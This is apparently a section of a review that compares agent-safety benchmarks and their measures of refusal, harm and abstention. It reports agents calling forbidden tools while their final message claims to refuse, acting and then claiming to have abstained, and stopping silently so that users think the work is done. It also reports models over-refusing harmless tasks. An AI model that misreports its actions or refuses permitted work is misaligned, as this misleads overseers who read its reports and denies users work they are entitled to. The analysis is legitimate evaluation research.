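Two models from 2024 illustrate another reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B had similar harm scores, 13.5% and 14.0%, although Claude refused 85% of the tasks and Llama only 70%. On the tasks they didn't refuse, Claude earned 91% of the points and Llama 46%. Llama's score on harmless versions of the tasks was similarly low, at 44%, so a lack of skill held it back. A model with Llama's refusal rate and Claude's skill would have had a harm score of about 27%.

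Runs marked as refusals weren't always harmless. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and earned 90.1% of the points on the rest. The tasks it didn't refuse account for 46.0 percentage points of its 48.4% harm score, so the remaining 2.4 must come from runs that the judge marked as refusals. Those runs earned about 5% of the available points on average.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. For three Claude models, the refusal rate was about seven percentage points higher in chat. All these percentages are multiples of 1/44, so each Claude difference probably comes from just three tasks. The chat requests also didn't match the agent tasks exactly, because they called for an answer rather than a series of actions.

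### Late refusals and failed attempts on websites

*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) replaces simulated tools with working copies of four kinds of website: a forum, a shop, a code-sharing platform and a shop-management system. It pairs each of its 250 harmful tasks with a harmless one that requires similar skills. In one pair, the agent has to send a shop's owner either a blackmail message or a thank-you note.

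They sorted runs on harmful tasks into four levels. Human graders applied these levels to 150 tasks for two models:

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses immediately | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 2. Starts, then refuses | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| 3. Tries but fails | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| 4. Completes the task | 6.2% | 22.2% |

About 70% of Claude's refusals came after it had started the task. The levels don't record what an agent had done by then, so refusing after opening the forum counts the same as refusing after publishing one of two abusive posts. Qwen almost never refused, and most of its runs were harmless only because it failed at the task.

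The paper gives two rates at which GPT-4o completed the harmful tasks. The 34.7% rate seems to come from a language-model judge, and the 22.8% rate from automatic checks of the website. By the automatic checks, GPT-4o completed 34.4% of the harmless tasks. It refused 31.4% of the harmful tasks.

Tur and colleagues tried to separate safety from skill with a *normalized safety score*. It considers only the pairs in which the agent completed the harmless task, and gives the share of these in which it did not complete the harmful one:

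$$\text{NSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i R(S_i)\,R(H_i)}{\sum_i R(S_i)},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ and $H_i$ are the harmless and harmful tasks in pair $i$. Claude scored 55.0% and Qwen 21.5%.

The correction is incomplete because the score also depends on luck. An agent that never refuses and completes each task with probability 0.3, independently of the others, would score 70%. This may help explain why Llama-3.2-90B scored higher than GPT-4o (34.0% against 31.7%) although it refused fewer of the harmful tasks (11% against 31%).

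### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses it when it has tools. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a matching version in which the model had five tools from that field, such as a tool for placing trades or one for retrieving patient records. A third version, also with tools, put more pressure on the model.

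Twenty fixed rules, one for each tool, determine whether a call is unsafe. For example, a call breaks a rule if it requests protected health data, leaves out a required approval or sends information to an unapproved recipient. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so false alarms were uncommon.

Let $\mathcal T_R$ be the set of requests that a model refused in chat. *Conditioned divergence* is the share of these for which the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools:

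$$\Delta^{\text{cond}}=\frac{\lvert\{t\in\mathcal T_R:\text{the call with tools is unsafe}\}\rvert}{\lvert\mathcal T_R\rvert}.$$

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 150/289, or 52%. The published rates also make it possible to calculate how often each model made an unsafe call for the requests it had *not* refused in chat:

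| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe tool calls for requests it had refused in chat than for those it had not, and Llama made them half as often. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that refusal in chat does not predict safety with tools is therefore too strong for individual requests. It is a fair warning about comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high.

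A low divergence does not necessarily mean good judgment. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

A model's refusal rate in chat determines which requests count toward its divergence, even though the researchers designed the measure so that the rate would not affect it. If Mistral refused only the most blatant requests, its divergence describes how it handles those 167, while Llama's covers 292 requests that may include subtler ones.

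The study is also limited to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current ones. The test ends with the model's first attempt to use a tool, and nothing executes the call. The chat prompts never mention tools while the other prompts name specific ones, so some of the divergence may come from the wording instead of the tools. Instructions do affect divergence, since a system prompt with explicit safety rules reduced Gemma's from 25% to 3%, though Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

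Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models the original AgentHarm tasks and changed only the system prompt, the available tools and one added instruction. Describing the model as an autonomous agent without giving it tools had little effect on refusal. Giving it tools but telling it to answer in prose lowered the refusal rate by 6 to 39 percentage points. Telling it to use the tools brought the total drop to 16 to 84 points.

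The tools themselves therefore seem to affect whether a model refuses. The size of the effect is less certain because the team measured refusal differently in the two settings. They used a language model to judge chat replies, but checked runs with tools for calls to the relevant functions.

The models still appeared to recognize harm when they had tools. A simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations in chat also separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But with tools, a request had to register as more harmful than in chat before the model refused it.

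### Declining and acting in the same run

Conditioned divergence compares two separate runs. In an earlier study, *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for refusal and forbidden tool use in the same run. They counted a *GAP* when a model called a forbidden tool but its final message declined the request and contained none of the personal data planted in the test. The study had no chat condition, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a comparison of chat with tool use.

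The study covered six leading models of early 2026 and six fields, including pharmaceuticals and law. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs on harmful requests, even though the system prompt in those runs told the models to check that each action was authorised. Every model produced some of these cases. In three quarters of them, the model made exactly one forbidden call.

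The 5% rate covers all runs, most of which contained no refusal that an action could contradict. The share of refusals that accompanied a forbidden tool call is more informative. With the cautious system prompt, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, it reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

Anyone who monitored only GPT-5.2's final messages in that condition would have been wrong about four out of five refusals. In some of these cases, though, the model did not do what it claimed to refuse. The final message comes after the tool calls, so the model may have retrieved the data, recognised the problem and then withheld it. Opening a patient's record is still a breach of privacy, though a smaller one than passing it on.

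The study also shows how avoiding tools can look like good judgment. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

With the neutral prompt, software that blocked forbidden calls reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points. It did not noticeably change how often the models attempted such calls.

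### One exchange or a whole task

Gupta and colleagues scored only a first attempt, so a model might still have refused later in the task. Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusal after one exchange with refusal over a whole AgentHarm task, in which the model kept calling tools and reading the results until it stopped. The next table shows refusal rates in percent for this comparison and for their comparison of chat and tools. The two comparisons use different sets of prompts, because the first leaves out prompts that hint at which tool to use.

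| Model | Chat | Tools, one exchange | Tools, one exchange (all prompts) | Tools, whole task (all prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 29.5 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 45.4 | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 67.3 | 59.2 | 57.6 |
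| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 79.4 | 75.9 | 69.7 |

The refusal rate after one exchange differed from the rate over the whole task by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The rate was higher over the whole task for four models and lower for the other four. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for almost half of the total difference. Without it, the average is 3.8 points.

This is compatible with the large gaps between chat and tool use, because going from chat to one exchange with tools gives the model a way to act. Going from one exchange with tools to a whole task only gives it more turns. Qwen3-32B's refusal rate falls by 67 points when it gets tools and changes by 3 when it gets more turns.

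For most of these models, then, testing one exchange with tools gives a reasonable estimate of how often the model would refuse over the whole task, while testing it in chat does not. The team presents the comparison as indicative because the prompts and lists of tools also differed somewhat between the two tests. The average can mislead for individual models. Llama-3.1-8B refused four times as often over the whole task as in the single exchange, and it was also the least capable of completing the tasks.

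Similar refusal rates don't imply similar harm. A task counts as refused if it *ends* in a refusal, even if the model made harmful tool calls before that. A refusal on the tenth turn may therefore come too late to prevent damage, whereas a model that refuses after a single exchange has had little time to do any.

### Refusing harmless work

An agent that refused everything would get a perfect result on every measure so far except the normalized safety score, which would be undefined. Over-refusal therefore needs its own test, as it does in chat.

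In early tests, the agents in AgentHarm rarely refused the harmless versions of its tasks. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that, in chat without tools, their eight models refused between 23% and 61% of these harmless tasks. These figures exclude replies that only pointed out that the model had no suitable tools.

In chat, gpt-oss-20b refused 99.8% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, but it also refused 61% of the harmless ones, so a refusal in chat may be weak evidence that a model recognized harm. Some of the drop in refusals when a model gets tools could come from a general tendency to refuse tasks it lacks the tools to do. To measure how much, evaluators would also have to compare refusals of harmless tasks with and without tools.

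Making a model more cautious can also stop it from doing useful work. Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activations that was associated with refusal, and strengthened it while the model had tools. At the strongest setting that still let Qwen write coherent text, unsafe calls fell from 54% of harmful requests to 24%, but tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a setting that prevented nearly all unsafe calls also prevented 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. A milder setting for Mistral reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without affecting calls on harmless requests.

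### Tasks an agent should stop

An agent sometimes has to decline a request even when the user means no harm. Suppose a traveller asks it to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds that the next flight has no window seats, the traveller is left without a booking. The agent should have checked for window seats before cancelling and, finding none, asked the traveller what to do. Its reason to stop would have been a fact it could discover, not a low estimate of its own chance of success.

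*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of agent tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and abstain from the other, by refusing or asking for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two records that contradict each other. *Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right.

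This measure penalises both kinds of error. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts with probability $p$ regardless of the content has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. They got there in different ways:

| | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should |
|---|---|---|
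| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. It failed 23.5% of the tasks it should have carried out, but not all of these failures were over-refusals, because an agent also fails such a task if it tries but doesn't complete the required action.

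The agent abstained and explained itself in 59.9% of the runs in which it should have abstained. In 17.8%, it took no critical action but never told the user it was declining, so the user might believe the work was done. In 19.7%, it simply went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have abstained, which Liu and colleagues call *post-hoc abstention*. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

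The agents often had the information they needed. When the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it. Agents were also no more likely to abstain correctly in tasks where a mistaken action would change something (58.5%) than in tasks that asked only for information (61.8%).

The type of problem mattered more than when it became visible. Average paired accuracy was 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool but 28% when its sources disagreed. A missing tool is hard to overlook, whereas an agent that finds two conflicting dates can pick one and continue.

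Language models generated all the tasks, but three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show whether an agent that abstained correctly would do so again.

### Five runs under the existing measures

The hiring task shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that searching for signs of pregnancy and sending rejections are both forbidden, and that an AgentHarm-style harm score gives a quarter of the points for each of the four calls that succeeds. AgentAbstain, by contrast, checks only for actions that change something, here sending the rejections.

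| What the agent does | Harm score | Refuses in words | SafeArena level | Forbidden call | GAP | AgentAbstain outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 0 | yes | 1 | no | no | correct abstention |
| Searches the posts, then refuses | 0.5 | yes | 2 | yes | yes | correct abstention |
| Searches the posts, can't find the addresses | 0.5 | no | 3 | yes | no | no action, but no refusal |
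| Sends the rejections, then claims to have declined | 1 | yes | 4 | yes | yes | post-hoc abstention |
| Sends the rejections and reports success | 1 | no | 4 | yes | no | no abstention |

The harm score is the same for the agent that chose to stop after the search and the one that got stuck. SafeArena's levels separate those two, but not the agent that admits sending the rejections from the one that denies it. AgentAbstain's categories do separate the last two, but they count a refusal after the search as fully correct, because reading private posts changes nothing in the system.

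If these were five different requests, the agent would have a refusal rate of 60% and a mean harm score of 0.6. It would also have made a forbidden call in two of the three cases it refused. If the model had refused all five requests in chat, conditioned divergence over the whole runs would be 80%. It would be zero if only the first call were scored, as in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, because opening a shortlist breaks no rule.

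The table also doesn't show whether the agent would do the harmless version of the job, such as inviting everyone on the shortlist to an interview. An agent that refused both versions would have a harm score of zero and a perfect refusal rate on the harmful one. AgentHarm would show the unnecessary refusal only in its separate results for harmless tasks, and SafeArena's normalized score would exclude the pair. AgentAbstain's paired accuracy would give the agent no credit.
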